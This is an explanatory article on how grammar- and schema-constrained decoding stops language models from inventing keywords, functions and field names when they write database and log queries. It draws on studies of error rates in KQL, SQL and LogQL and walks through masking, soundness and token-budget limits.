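# Grammar- and vocabulary-constrained generation of queries by language models, and how far it prevents invented syntax

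## Query languages, grammars and how a model writes a query

A query language is a formal language for requesting records from a data system. The best known is SQL, which is used for relational databases; others search logs, metrics or graphs. Large language models now translate plain-language questions into queries, but they repeatedly invent syntax, such as a keyword, function or field name that looks right but does not exist in the target system. Constrained decoding is a way to prevent this while the model is writing. Before the model adds each piece of text, a program works out which pieces could still lead to a valid query and excludes the rest. The model then selects from the remaining pieces using its own probabilities.

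### Query languages, dialects and schemas

KQL (Kusto Query Language), which Microsoft uses across its monitoring and security products, has a layout common to many log-search languages. Microsoft's overview describes a KQL query as a read-only request that passes a table through a chain of operators separated by pipe characters (`|`). Each operator takes a table as input and outputs a table. The overview's example starts with a table of storms, filters it to November 2007, then to Florida, and counts the remaining rows (28).

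KQL is a domain-specific language, meaning one designed for a particular kind of work. *Xpert* (2023), a paper on recommending KQL queries to engineers who handle incidents, lists similar languages, including PromQL for the Prometheus monitoring system and SPL for the log platform Splunk. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Grammar Prompting for Domain-Specific Language Generation with Large Language Models* that a model is unlikely to have seen such a specialised language often enough in training to learn its full syntax.

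The languages are also similar enough to be confused with one another. A dialect is the version of a query language that one product accepts, with its own keywords and functions, so whether a word counts as invented depends on the dialect. For example, according to Axiom's documentation, the function that counts distinct values is `dcount` in APL, Axiom's own log language, and `dc` in Splunk. KQL also has `dcount`, but there it returns an estimate, according to Microsoft's reference page, and `count_distinct` gives the exact figure. KQL is also case-sensitive throughout, so `Where` can't be used in place of `where`.

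A schema is the set of tables, fields, labels and relations in one database. Two companies can run the same product, and so the same dialect, with different schemas. Customers of Microsoft Sentinel, a security product that uses KQL, can define their own tables. A model cannot recall the field names in a new private table, so it has to find them in its prompt or guess.

### A toy language for searching logins

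A very small language is easier to take apart than KQL. The one below has a single table, `logins`, with one row per login attempt and four fields: `user`, `ip` (the network address), `time` and `result`, which holds either `"ok"` or `"fail"`. A query names the table and passes it through any number of stages. The stage `where` keeps the rows that meet a condition, `extend` adds a computed field, and `summarize` groups the rows and computes one number per group. That number comes from one of two aggregates, `count` (how many rows) or `dcount` (how many distinct values). The only other function, `hourofday`, extracts the hour from a time. So this query counts login attempts for each hour of the day:

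```
logins | extend hour = hourofday(time) | summarize count() by hour
```

A grammar is a finite set of rules that defines which strings belong to a language. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) gives the standard definition in four parts: a set of non-terminal symbols, a set of terminal symbols, a set of production rules and a start symbol. For the toy language, in the usual notation (Backus–Naur Form, or BNF), the rules are these:

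```
query     ::= NAME stage*
stage     ::= "|" "where" value compare value
            | "|" "extend" NAME "=" value
            | "|" "summarize" aggregate "by" NAME
aggregate ::= "count" "(" ")" | "dcount" "(" NAME ")"
value     ::= NAME | STRING | NUMBER | "hourofday" "(" value ")"
compare   ::= "==" | "<" | ">"
```

The words in lower case without quotation marks are the non-terminals, and `query` is the start symbol. Each rule gives the possible replacements for the non-terminal on its left. A bar outside quotation marks separates alternatives, and a star means "zero or more". The terminals, which no rule breaks down further, are everything in quotation marks plus `NAME`, `STRING` and `NUMBER`, each of which stands for a class of spellings.

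This grammar is context-free. Every rule has a single non-terminal on its left, so the rule applies wherever that non-terminal turns up, whatever stands around it. Context-free rules can describe nesting: `value` occurs inside its own definition, so calls to `hourofday` may sit inside one another to any depth, and each opening parenthesis must find its partner. (Nesting them makes no sense, since an hour has no hour of its own. The grammar permits it anyway.)

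Two programs apply these rules to actual text. The lexer cuts the characters into terminals. It has a pattern for each class, so that a `NAME` is a letter followed by any letters, digits or underscores, and it skips the spaces. Where several cuts are possible, the usual policy is to take the longest match, as the SQL lexer in *GRID* (2026), a constrained-decoding system for company databases, does. Under this policy `count_distinct` is one `NAME`. It is not the keyword `count` with some debris after it. When a word fits both a keyword and `NAME`, as `where` does, the toy lexer picks the keyword, which means that nobody can call a field `where`. (KQL has an escape for this, a bracket-and-quote notation around the word.)

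The parser takes the terminals from the lexer and checks whether the rules can produce them in that order. An ordinary parser works on a finished query, but constrained decoding needs an incremental parser, which can analyse an unfinished query and report what may follow. Given `logins |`, an incremental parser for the toy language returns only `where`, `extend` and `summarize`. *SQLoom* (2026) uses such a parser to train a model to write SQL, and adds the schema to the parser so that only the names of real tables are legal after `FROM`.

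### A faulty draft

Suppose an analyst asks for "distinct IP addresses of failed logins, by user". Here is a model's draft, with the correct query under it:

```
logins | filter status == "fail" | summarize count_distinct(ip) by user
logins | where result == "fail" | summarize dcount(ip) by user
```

The keyword `filter`, the field `status` and the function `count_distinct` in the draft are all invented, though each is a reasonable guess. Both `filter`, which Microsoft documents as an equivalent of `where`, and `count_distinct` exist in KQL, so a model trained on a lot of KQL could easily carry them over into a related dialect.

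The toy parser stops at `filter` because the lexer has classed it as a `NAME`, and the grammar allows only the three stage keywords after a pipe. If someone corrects that word, the parser stops next at `count_distinct`, another `NAME` where only `count` or `dcount` is allowed. But it accepts `status`, because the rule for `value` allows any `NAME`. The grammar doesn't list the table's fields, so catching this error requires the schema.

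### How a model arrives at each word

A language model writes a query one token at a time, like any other text, choosing each token from a fixed vocabulary of text pieces. The notes for *COMS 4705*, a Columbia University course on language processing, illustrate that common words tend to be single tokens, while rare ones are split into several. The word `by` is probably one token, and `dcount` might be two, `d` and `count`. Token boundaries are unrelated to the boundaries between terminals. In an example from *SQLoom*, the name of a table called `student` may begin with the token `stu`. A program that checks tokens against a grammar must therefore handle incomplete words.

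At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far, and converts the scores into probabilities. If $u_v$ is the score of token $v$, its probability is

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(u_v/\tau)}{\sum_{w} \exp(u_w/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and $\tau$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses (1 leaves the model's distribution as it is). Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, work through an example with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

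The next step, called decoding, is to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so the same prompt gives the same output each time. Jurafsky and Martin consider greedy text too generic and repetitive for most purposes, but generic wording is not a problem in a query, and researchers who test query generation often decode greedily.

Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would come out about one time in three. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. At $\tau = 0.5$ the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, at $\tau = 0.1$ it reaches 0.95, and as $\tau$ approaches zero sampling becomes greedy decoding. Plain sampling picks odd tokens fairly often because, although each is improbable, there are so many of them. One odd token can break a whole query, whereas an odd word in an essay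 does little harm.

Both methods choose one token at each step and never revise the choice. Beam search keeps several unfinished candidates. At each step it extends every candidate with every possible token, multiplies the probabilities along each path, and keeps the $k$ most probable paths, where $k$ is the beam width. In the following example, the beam width is 2, each word of the toy query is one token, and the probabilities are made up. After `logins |`, `filter` has a probability of 0.5 and `where` has 0.4. After `filter`, `status` has 0.4 and `result` has 0.3; after `where`, `result` has 0.7 and `status` has 0.2. Greedy decoding picks `filter` and then `status`, for a path probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Beam search still has `where` as a candidate after the first step, so it finds the more probable path `where result`, at 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

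Beam search is biased towards short outputs because a longer text's score is the product of more probabilities, which makes it lower. *Machine Translation*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes the usual remedy, which is to divide the logarithm of the text's probability by its length. The chapter gives 5 to 10 as the normal range of beam widths for translation.

Beam search's better result in the toy example depended on the particular probabilities. If the probability of `result` after `where` were 0.4 instead of 0.7, the path's probability would fall to 0.16, and beam search would also choose `filter status`. Greedy decoding, sampling and beam search all use only the model's probabilities, without checking the dialect or the schema.

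### Three levels of correctness

A query can be correct at three levels: it parses, every name in it exists, and it answers the question. The request about failed logins gives an example of a failure at each level, followed by the query that passes all of them:

```
logins | filter result == "fail" | summarize dcount(ip) by user   -> does not parse
logins | where status == "fail" | summarize dcount(ip) by user    -> parses, but no field "status"
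logins | where result == "fail" | summarize count() by user       -> all names real, wrong question
logins | where result == "fail" | summarize dcount(ip) by user    -> correct
```

The query with `count()` returns the number of failed attempts per user, but the analyst wanted the number of addresses those attempts came from. This mistake is the most dangerous of the four because the query still runs. A query that does not parse, or that names a missing field, normally produces an error message that somebody notices. A query with real names and the wrong meaning produces a table of numbers with no sign of a problem. In security work, it may return nothing. Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues (2025) warn in *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* that a KQL query that filters on the wrong column silently returns no rows, so a real attack can go unseen.

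The levels are nested, and Wang and colleagues express part of this in symbols. The valid programs of a domain-specific language form a set $D$, which lies inside $L(G)$, the set of all strings that the grammar $G$ generates. $L(G)$ in turn lies inside the set of all possible strings. The toy query with `status` belongs to $L(G)$ but not to $D$.

Measuring the levels separately is useful because a model can do well on one and badly on the next. Muzammil and colleagues do this for 230 questions about security logs. They use Microsoft's own KQL parser to check whether each query parses and, separately, whether its columns exist in the tables it names. Without the schema in its prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.970 on syntax but only 0.274 on the column check. As a proxy for the third level, they compare the tables, filter columns and filter values in the generated query with those in a reference query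 that a person wrote. In one example, the model searched the right email table but dropped one of the three columns that the reference filters on. That query gets full marks for its table and 0.67 for its columns, although it would not run, because the model wrote the operator `has_any` as if it were a function.

Research on SQL mostly relies on one measure, execution accuracy, which is the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as a reference query. Chermsirivatana and MacCormick (2026), in *Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling*, run both queries on the database and compare the rows, ignoring their order unless the reference query sorts them. They use the 1,034 questions in the development set of Spider, a widely used collection of English questions with matching SQL. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack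 Classification* (2026) uses the same questions and measure, with one query per question generated by greedy decoding.

Execution accuracy depends heavily on the decoding method. Chermsirivatana and MacCormick kept the grammar fixed and raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 0.351 with greedy decoding (beam width 1) to 0.505 with a beam width of 8. A comparison between two systems therefore means little if one used a wider beam than the other.

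Execution accuracy can also count a wrong query as correct. If no user in the log had failed twice from the same address, `count()` and `dcount(ip)` would return identical numbers. Queries that do not parse, use a made-up field or answer a different question all score zero, so a rise in execution accuracy does not by itself show which of these faults became rarer.

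## What models invent, how often and why

The evidence on invention comes from researchers who read failed queries themselves or check the names in them separately. They have found invented keywords and clauses, invented functions, and invented names of things in the schema. Some examples:

| Kind | Language | The model wrote | Correct form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause | Oracle SQL | `TOP n` | `FETCH FIRST n ROWS ONLY` |
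| Function | SQLite SQL | `YEAR(x)` | `STRFTIME('%Y', x)` |
| Function | LogQL | `calculate_over_time` | `count_over_time` |
| Table | Oracle SQL | `ORDERS_SUMMARY` | `ORDERS` |
| Column | Oracle SQL | `O.ORDERDATE` | `O.O_ORDERDATE` |
| Label | LogQL | `app` | `application` |
| Field | Datadog's log language | `status.code` | `@http.status_code` |

Invented keywords tend to be real keywords of another dialect. `TOP n` is how Microsoft's SQL Server limits a result to *n* rows. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, found it in queries that GPT-4o-mini had written for an Oracle database. They also found SQL Server's square brackets inside Oracle's `PIVOT` clause, which turns rows into columns. *TAHOE* (2026), a paper on learning hints for SQL generation from past errors, attributes the queries that a database rejects to dialect mismatches of this sort, in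 keywords, function names and quoting. (A quoting mistake isn't quite an invention. BIRD, a collection of questions and SQL queries that is harder than Spider, has a table named `order`. A model that leaves out the quotation marks has used a real name, but the database reads it as the keyword.)

Shen, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, examined 4,602 wrong SQL queries by hand. Every invented function they found was for arithmetic or dates. CHESS, one of the systems they studied, wrote `DIVIDE(a, b)` where SQL uses the operator `/`. It also wrote `YEAR(x)`, a MySQL function, although its prompt said that the query would run in SQLite. Seshagiri, Balyan and colleagues (2024), in *Chatting with Logs*, found an invented function, `calculate_over_time`, in a model's output for LogQL, the query language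 of Grafana's open-source log store Loki. The model's prompt had contained documentation and example queries.

Schema names go wrong in more ways. `ORDERS_SUMMARY` is a plausible table name, but no such table exists. `O.ORDERDATE` uses `O` as short for the table `ORDERS`, but omits the table prefix that starts every column name in this database. Sometimes the column exists in a different table, as when a query selects `c_name`, a column of `CUSTOMER`, from `LINEITEM`. That column counts as invented if the check covers only `LINEITEM`, but not if it covers the whole database.

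A missing field normally produces an error message, but Shen and colleagues describe two situations in which SQLite reports no error, so counting error messages misses some inventions. If the query puts quotation marks around a column name that doesn't exist, SQLite treats the name as text. If the name is in a subquery, SQLite also looks for it in the outer query's tables. In one case, a subquery tried to select `disp_id` from the table `client`, which has no such column. SQLite found a `disp_id` in the outer query's table, `card`, and the filter became true for every row.

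### How often, when the schema is not in the prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested what a model does without a schema. They wrote 500 questions about TPC-H, a standard test database with eight tables on customers, orders and suppliers, and ran the generated queries on a live Oracle system. When GPT-4o-mini received only the question, 488 of its 500 queries (97.6%) failed to run. Of the 12 that ran, 11 gave the right result, which the paper attributes to the question happening to name a table. Mishra and colleagues then read 50 of the failed queries and put 41 down to tables or columns that don't exist, 7 to real columns on the wrong table, and only 2 to another dialect's syntax.

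This experiment mainly measures guessing. The prompt didn't identify the database, so the model could not know that the order date column had an `O_` prefix. A human expert in Oracle SQL would have failed in the same way. When the prompt included a handwritten description of the schema, the number of queries that failed to run fell from 488 to 25, and 310 queries gave the right result.

Muzammil and colleagues had nine models write KQL queries for the same 230 security questions, once with only the question and once with added descriptions of the nine tables that a search program ranked most relevant. The figures below show what share of the queries parse and what share pass the column check.

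| Model | Parses, no schema | Parses, with schema | Columns exist, no schema | Columns exist, with schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.900 | 0.930 | 0.700 | 0.861 |
| GPT-4o | 0.970 | 0.961 | 0.274 | 0.878 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.973 | 0.883 | 0.282 | 0.812 |
| Phi-4 | 0.845 | 0.694 | 0.029 | 0.516 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.810 | 0.862 | 0.027 | 0.710 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.826 | 0.641 | 0.003 | 0.413 |
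| Gemma-3-4B | 0.741 | 0.803 | 0.000 | 0.446 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.443 | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.332 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 0.623 | 0.664 | 0.007 | 0.279 |

Without the schema, the small models almost never got all the columns right, but GPT-5 did 70% of the time. GPT-5's result is far better than GPT-4o-mini's on Oracle, probably partly because the questions concern Microsoft Defender. Defender's tables are the same for every customer and Microsoft publishes their columns, so a model can learn them in training.

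The improvement in the last column isn't due to the schema alone, because in that condition the prompt also included two example queries and a program repaired some errors afterwards. A query can also fail to parse without containing anything invented, so the parsing scores need careful interpretation. Muzammil and colleagues found that 28.6% of the parser errors in DeepSeek Coder's queries (with the schema) concerned stray Markdown formatting and 24.6% incomplete fragments. For four of the nine models, fewer queries parsed with the longer prompt than without it.

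In a middle case, the model starts without the schema but can look it up. Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST-SQL*, gave Qwen3-8B the questions from BIRD's development set and let it query the database for table and column names before answering. Invented tables and columns, one of five categories of failure, accounted for 26.4% of failures when the model had no rules on how to proceed. That share fell to 14.2% when the model had to run a candidate query before submitting it, and to 2.8% when it also had to commit to a list of verified tables and columns before writing any SQL.

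These percentages are shares of the failures, not of all queries, so they can't be compared directly with the 97.6% for Oracle. But they do show that the model made up some names even though it could have looked up every one it needed. Jian and colleagues suggest that, over a long interaction, models lose track of what they have looked up and fall back on what they learned in training.

### How often, when the schema is in the prompt

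Shen and colleagues studied 4,602 wrong queries from four text-to-SQL systems, which used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o on the Spider and BIRD questions. All four systems put schema information in the prompt. The researchers sorted the errors into 27 types. A reader could recognise 26.0% of the errors without knowing the question. This share includes all invented functions, tables and columns, but also several other faults, such as dividing one whole number by another and losing the fraction. Invention therefore accounted for at most 26% of the errors, and probably much less.

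The Oracle results support the same conclusion. With the schema in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini got 190 of the 500 questions wrong, but 165 of those 190 queries ran without an error. Invention, which had caused nearly all the failures, now caused only a small share of them.

Small models, at least, can still invent columns when they are given the schema. In *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B for 60 queries on Spider databases, with the schema in every prompt, and found 11 invented columns. When they also listed the legal columns of the table in question, they found 4.

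Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026), in *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, studied when such errors appear. They broke the reference queries for 500 BIRD questions into simpler runnable queries, giving 1,384 steps. Five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini) then wrote SQL for each step with the schema in the prompt, and a program labelled the errors by fixed rules. The two most common labels were "schema contradiction" and "clause abuse".

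A query can receive either label without inventing anything. Clause abuse means that the query has a real clause, such as `LIMIT` or `GROUP BY`, that the reference query lacks. Schema contradiction covers unknown tables and columns, but the rule also flags some harmless wildcards, and real columns whose table the query omits. Nobody checked the labels systematically against human judgment.

For most kinds of error, including schema contradiction, a model that had made the error in an earlier step was more likely to make it in the final query. This tendency was generally stronger when the prompt included the model's own earlier questions and queries. A model may copy its own invented name once that name appears in the prompt, but the study wasn't designed to test causes.

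An older study, *A Comparative Study of DSL Code Generation* (Bassamzadeh and Methani, Microsoft, 2024), shows the same problem in a language with far more function names than most query languages have. The language automates office workflows, such as posting a message when somebody submits a form, and each step calls one of about 700 functions (APIs) that belong to other software. The study tested GPT-4 on 1,000 requests, with a few similar workflows in the prompt as examples.

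The published results give only the differences between set-ups, but these imply a minimum for the original rates. Adding descriptions of the functions in the examples cut the share of workflows with a made-up parameter name by 20 percentage points, so that share must have been at least 20% before. Using more and better-chosen examples cut the share with a made-up function name by 8.5 points. The true original rates may be well above these minimums. The figures are for GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

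### Why models invent

Some languages don't appear often enough in the training data. Seshagiri and colleagues attribute the poor results on LogQL to this, and they count more than 50 log query languages, each tied to one platform. Before any extra training, GPT-4o correctly answered between 21% and 28% of the LogQL questions that ask for a number, depending on the application that produced the logs. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 stayed below 8%. After training on about 200 pairs of questions and queries, GPT-4o reached 74% to 82%.

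Such a large gain from so few examples suggests that the model had lacked knowledge rather than ability. But the examples came from the same three applications as the test questions, so they taught the model the label names and log formats as well as the language, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. A rate for one log language also can't be assumed to hold for another, because models are trained on different amounts of text about KQL, PromQL, Splunk's SPL and Elastic's languages.

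Other names are hard to guess because they carry little or no meaning. The extreme case is Wikidata, a public knowledge base queried in SPARQL, where the identifier for the relation "spouse" is P26. A model with good English can guess that a table of orders has a date column, but it has to remember P26 or look it up. A wrong number is also hard to notice because it often belongs to another real relation, such as P25 ("mother") or P27 ("country of citizenship"). The `O_` prefixes in the Oracle database are a milder version of the same problem.

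Names also change after training ends. Bassamzadeh and Methani mention constant updates to function names as one reason for the inventions in their workflow language. For a companion paper, *Plan with Code* (2024), they picked ten functions, removed every workflow that used them from the training data, and trained a model on the rest. On functions from the training data, this kind of trained model made up slightly fewer function names than GPT-4 with examples and descriptions in its prompt. On the ten unseen functions it made up more, by 1.5 percentage points. One would expect this reversal if training mostly teaches names. However, the unseen functions had only 136 test cases, so 1.5 points is about two workflows.

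Finally, familiarity with a similar language may lead a model to use the wrong syntax. Zhang and colleagues describe a clear case in TileLang, a language for writing kernels rather than queries. Kernels are the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a graphics chip. TVMScript, a related language, declares a block of data with `T.Buffer`, while TileLang now uses `T.Tensor`. Without constraints, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 236 billion parameters, repeatedly wrote `T.Buffer`. All eight programs in the first test used forms that don't work in TileLang, and all four programs in a stricter rerun also failed.

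Researchers call this negative transfer. It differs from plain ignorance because the model assigns a high probability to a specific wrong answer. `T.Buffer` scores high because it is correct in so much similar code. Zhang and colleagues argue that such errors can therefore persist as models become more capable, since a stronger model may have learned the neighbouring language even better. The TileLang case is also partly a problem of changing names, because `T.Buffer` is an older spelling that TileLang has deprecated.

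In a more controlled test from the same paper, the researchers wrote a private library for handling tables that differed systematically from pandas, the usual Python library for this. When the prompt included the full documentation, all 18 generated programs passed. When it included only the function names, or no documentation at all, the programs used functions and parameters from pandas. The private library could not have been in any model's training data, and the errors came from the closest equivalent that was, as `TOP n` and `YEAR(x)` do in SQL.

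### Current frontier models

None of these studies measures how often the strongest models of late 2026 invent names or functions in a query. The most recent commercial models they cover are Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested these three on 100 questions about a retail database. With the schema in the prompt, the models answered between 45.5% and 50.5% of the questions correctly.

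That sounds poor, but it isn't evidence of invented syntax. Rumiantsau and Fokeev use "hallucination" for any wrong answer that the system gives with confidence, including one from a query in which every name is real. They also tried adding a four-kilobyte document that explained the company's terms and conventions, for example which table to use for online sales. Accuracy rose by 17 to 23 points. Since the models already had the real table and column names, much of the original trouble must have been with what the names meant. (Both researchers work for Cube, which sells software for writing down such definitions, so they have an interest in this result.)

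The KQL figures allow a rough comparison between GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. Without the schema, GPT-5 passed the column check far more often, at 0.700 against 0.274. With the schema, it did slightly worse, at 0.861 against 0.878. So GPT-5 reproduced many more of Microsoft's published columns from its training, but it was no better at keeping to the columns in its prompt. Even with the schema, about one in seven of its queries failed the check. Some of these failures may have occurred because the search program left a needed table out of the prompt.

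## How the mask blocks illegal tokens

A mask is a list that marks every token in the model's vocabulary as allowed or forbidden. A program called the checker works out a new mask before each step. The model reads the same prompt and computes its probabilities in the same way as it would without a mask.

### One decoding step

Suppose the toy query so far is `logins | ` and every terminal of the toy language is one token. A single step then goes as follows:

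1. The model gives `filter` a probability of 0.50, `where` 0.40 and `summarize` 0.05. The remaining 0.05 is spread over tokens that can't follow a pipe. (`extend` can, but in this example the model gives it practically nothing.)
2. The checker tests, for each token, whether the query with that token added could still become a legal one. Only `where`, `extend` and `summarize` pass.
3. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero, which removes 0.55 in total.
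4. It divides the surviving probabilities by their sum, 0.45, so that they add up to 1 again. `where` now has 0.889 and `summarize` 0.111.
5. It chooses a token in the usual way. Greedy decoding takes `where`, and sampling takes it about eight times in nine.

Step 2 tests whether a prefix is viable, which Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2027), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, define as having some valid continuation. In symbols, a text $x$ is a viable prefix under the grammar $G$ if there is a text $y$, possibly empty, such that $xy$ belongs to $L(G)$. For example, `logins | ` is viable because `where result == "fail"` would complete it, but `logins | filter` is not, because no continuation can make the query legal.

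Let $A(x)$ be the set of tokens that the checker allows after $x$. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v \mid x)$, the masked probability is

$$\tilde p(v \mid x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v \mid x)}{\sum_{v' \in A(x)} p(v' \mid x)} & \text{if } v \in A(x) \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) instead describes a method that adds minus infinity to the score of each forbidden token, then converts the scores to probabilities as usual. The result is the same because $\exp(-\infty) = 0$.

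A model stops writing by choosing a special end-of-text token, which the checker allows exactly when the text so far is a complete string of $L(G)$. The toy query `logins` is complete, so the model may stop there. It may not stop after `logins | `, but it may again after `logins | where result == "fail"`.

Rescaling doesn't change the order of the surviving tokens. If the model's favourite token is legal, greedy decoding picks it with or without the mask. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) states the consequence: under greedy decoding, masked and unmasked output agree on every token before the first one that the mask rejects. A query that would have been legal anyway therefore comes out unchanged. (Under sampling, a mask can distort the model's preferences among whole queries.)

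### What an open identifier lets through

The mask works less well at the next step of the toy example. After `where`, the model gives `result` a probability of 0.7 and `status` 0.2. Suppose the other 0.1 is on illegal tokens such as another pipe. The checker, like the toy parser, accepts both `result` and `status`, so rescaling raises `result` to 0.778 and `status` to 0.222, which makes the invented field slightly more likely.

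A place like this, where a grammar accepts any well-formed name, is called an open identifier. Zhang and colleagues, who found models writing `T.Buffer` in their TileLang tests, also tested a SQL grammar with an open identifier in the column position. All 90 resulting queries were well-formed SQL, but each named a column that doesn't exist. At one open identifier in a TileLang program, the mask allowed 32,451 different tokens as the start of the name. Qwen3-0.6B wrote `ictensorA_dsp`, which the program had never declared.

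The mask therefore blocks only the tokens that the grammar rules out. To block `status`, the grammar would need a closed list that allows only the table's real fields in this position.

### Soundness and completeness

A checker can err by allowing an illegal token or by blocking a legal one. Bhat and colleagues define a checker as sound if every token it allows after a viable prefix keeps the prefix viable, and as complete if it allows every token that does so.

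Soundness and the rule for the end-of-text token together guarantee that any query the model finishes is in $L(G)$. The empty text is viable as long as the grammar describes at least one query. Each allowed token then keeps the text viable, and the model can stop only when the text is in $L(G)$. This argument does not depend on how good the model is, so the guarantee holds for a tiny model as well as a frontier one.

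Soundness alone isn't very useful, though. A checker that allowed `logins` and then only the end-of-text token would be sound. A more realistic checker might wrongly block `dcount` and leave `count` as the only aggregate, so the analyst who wanted distinct addresses would get a legal query that counts login attempts. A complete checker avoids this because it allows every token the grammar permits, but it still blocks a real function if whoever wrote the grammar forgot to list it.

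An exact checker also always leaves the model at least one allowed token. A viable prefix is either a complete query, where the model can stop, or one that some further token can extend. This assumes that the model's tokens can spell out whatever the grammar requires, which Bhat and colleagues ensure by requiring every individual character to be a token.

Checkers are harder to implement correctly than to define. Parsing the whole query again for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, and token boundaries don't match the grammar's terminals, so programmers rely on precomputed tables and shortcuts. Bhat and colleagues report that Park and others found several optimised algorithms to be incorrect. Some produced strings outside the grammar, some masked valid tokens, and some never finished preprocessing even simple grammars.

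Park's group proposed its own algorithm, GreatGramma, to avoid such faults. While proving its soundness and completeness in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, Bhat and colleagues found that the published construction could wrongly allow the end-of-text token in the middle of an unfinished terminal. In the toy language, generation could stop at `logins | where result == "fai`, with the string still open. They corrected the construction and proved the corrected version.

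The main condition of their theorem is that some whitespace character can always separate two terminals without changing the meaning. This condition may fail in languages such as Python and YAML, where layout matters.

### Queries that the token limit cuts off

The guarantee covers only finished queries. Operators normally cap the number of tokens a model may write, to control cost and to stop output that would otherwise run on forever. If the model reaches the cap after writing `logins | where result == "fail" | summarize dcount(`, the output is a viable prefix made of legal tokens, but it isn't a complete query.

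A fragment like this at least causes an error. If the cap falls just before the second pipe, the truncated text is still a complete query, and it returns a list of failed logins instead of a count per user.

Kato and Tarashima (2026), in *TruncProof*, tested the effect of truncation by giving two small models, Gemma2-2B and Llama2-7B, 100 tasks that called for output in JSON, a common format for structured data. They capped the output at 1.1 times the length of the reference answer. Three existing constrained decoders, tried with several search methods, produced valid JSON in only 1% to 36% of cases, mainly because the models used tokens on spaces and line breaks that make JSON easier to read. Asking for compact output in the prompt helped slightly in some set-ups and made results worse in others.

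The remedy is a mask that takes the remaining budget into account. Let $d(x)$ be the smallest number of tokens that would turn $x$ into a complete query, or zero if it already is one. With $r$ tokens left, a budget-aware mask allows token $v$ only if

$$1 + d(xv) \le r$$

In the toy language, adding another stage to the query `logins | where result == "fail"` takes at least five tokens, one for the pipe and four for the shortest `where` or `extend` stage. If four tokens are left, the mask blocks the pipe and the model has to stop. If five are left, the mask allows the pipe followed by `where` or `extend`, but not `summarize`, because even `summarize count() by user` takes six tokens after the pipe.

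The analyst's question needs `summarize`, so the mask has turned a broken query into a legal one that answers a different question. Kato and Tarashima's results show the same effect. Their budget-aware mask made 100% of the outputs valid with both models, but with greedy decoding, only 21% of Gemma's outputs matched the reference exactly, compared with 22% for the best of the older decoders. A much slower tree search, which tries many continuations before choosing a token, raised Gemma's exact-match rate to 58%.

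*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) studies budget-aware masks for finite automata, which can't describe nesting of unlimited depth. On the schemas it tests, the token budget has no influence until the last 17 to 38 tokens, so it doesn't change outputs that have enough room. The decoder can also report before it starts that no valid output fits the budget. The paper proves that the mask is the least restrictive possible, because if a mask allows even one more token, some model will produce an invalid output.

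Nested languages such as SQL are harder, because the shortest way to finish depends on everything still open. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, precompute these distances up to a fixed depth of nesting, which for SQL took 3 hours and 40 minutes. On the 1,034 Spider questions, with a cap of 120 tokens, all of their queries parsed. With SynCode, a constrained decoder that ignores the budget, 90.7% parsed for Llama-3.1-8B and 98.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. Without any mask the shares were 92.9% and 96.2%, so an ordinary mask was hardly better than none at this cap. (The SynCode results for a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, repeat those for Llama-3.1-8B in every column, including the running time, which looks like a copying error.)

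Collura and colleagues also report an execution accuracy of 61.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, against 43.2% with SynCode. Most of the gain comes from beam search rather than the budget.

*Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* uses a different design, in which the decoder always keeps one verified ending available. It departs from that ending only when the model prefers another token that also leads to a verified ending within the budget.

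### Impossible versus unlikely

Zhang and colleagues distinguish masking from other remedies by its effect on the support set, the tokens that the decoder can emit at all. Better prompts and further training shift probability among these tokens, whereas a mask removes some of them.

The difference between prompting and masking grows with the number of names in a query. Suppose a good prompt lowers the chance of an invented name to 1% at each place where a name is needed, and a query has ten such places. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one invention is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. With a mask that excludes invented names, the chance is zero, no matter how many queries the model generates.

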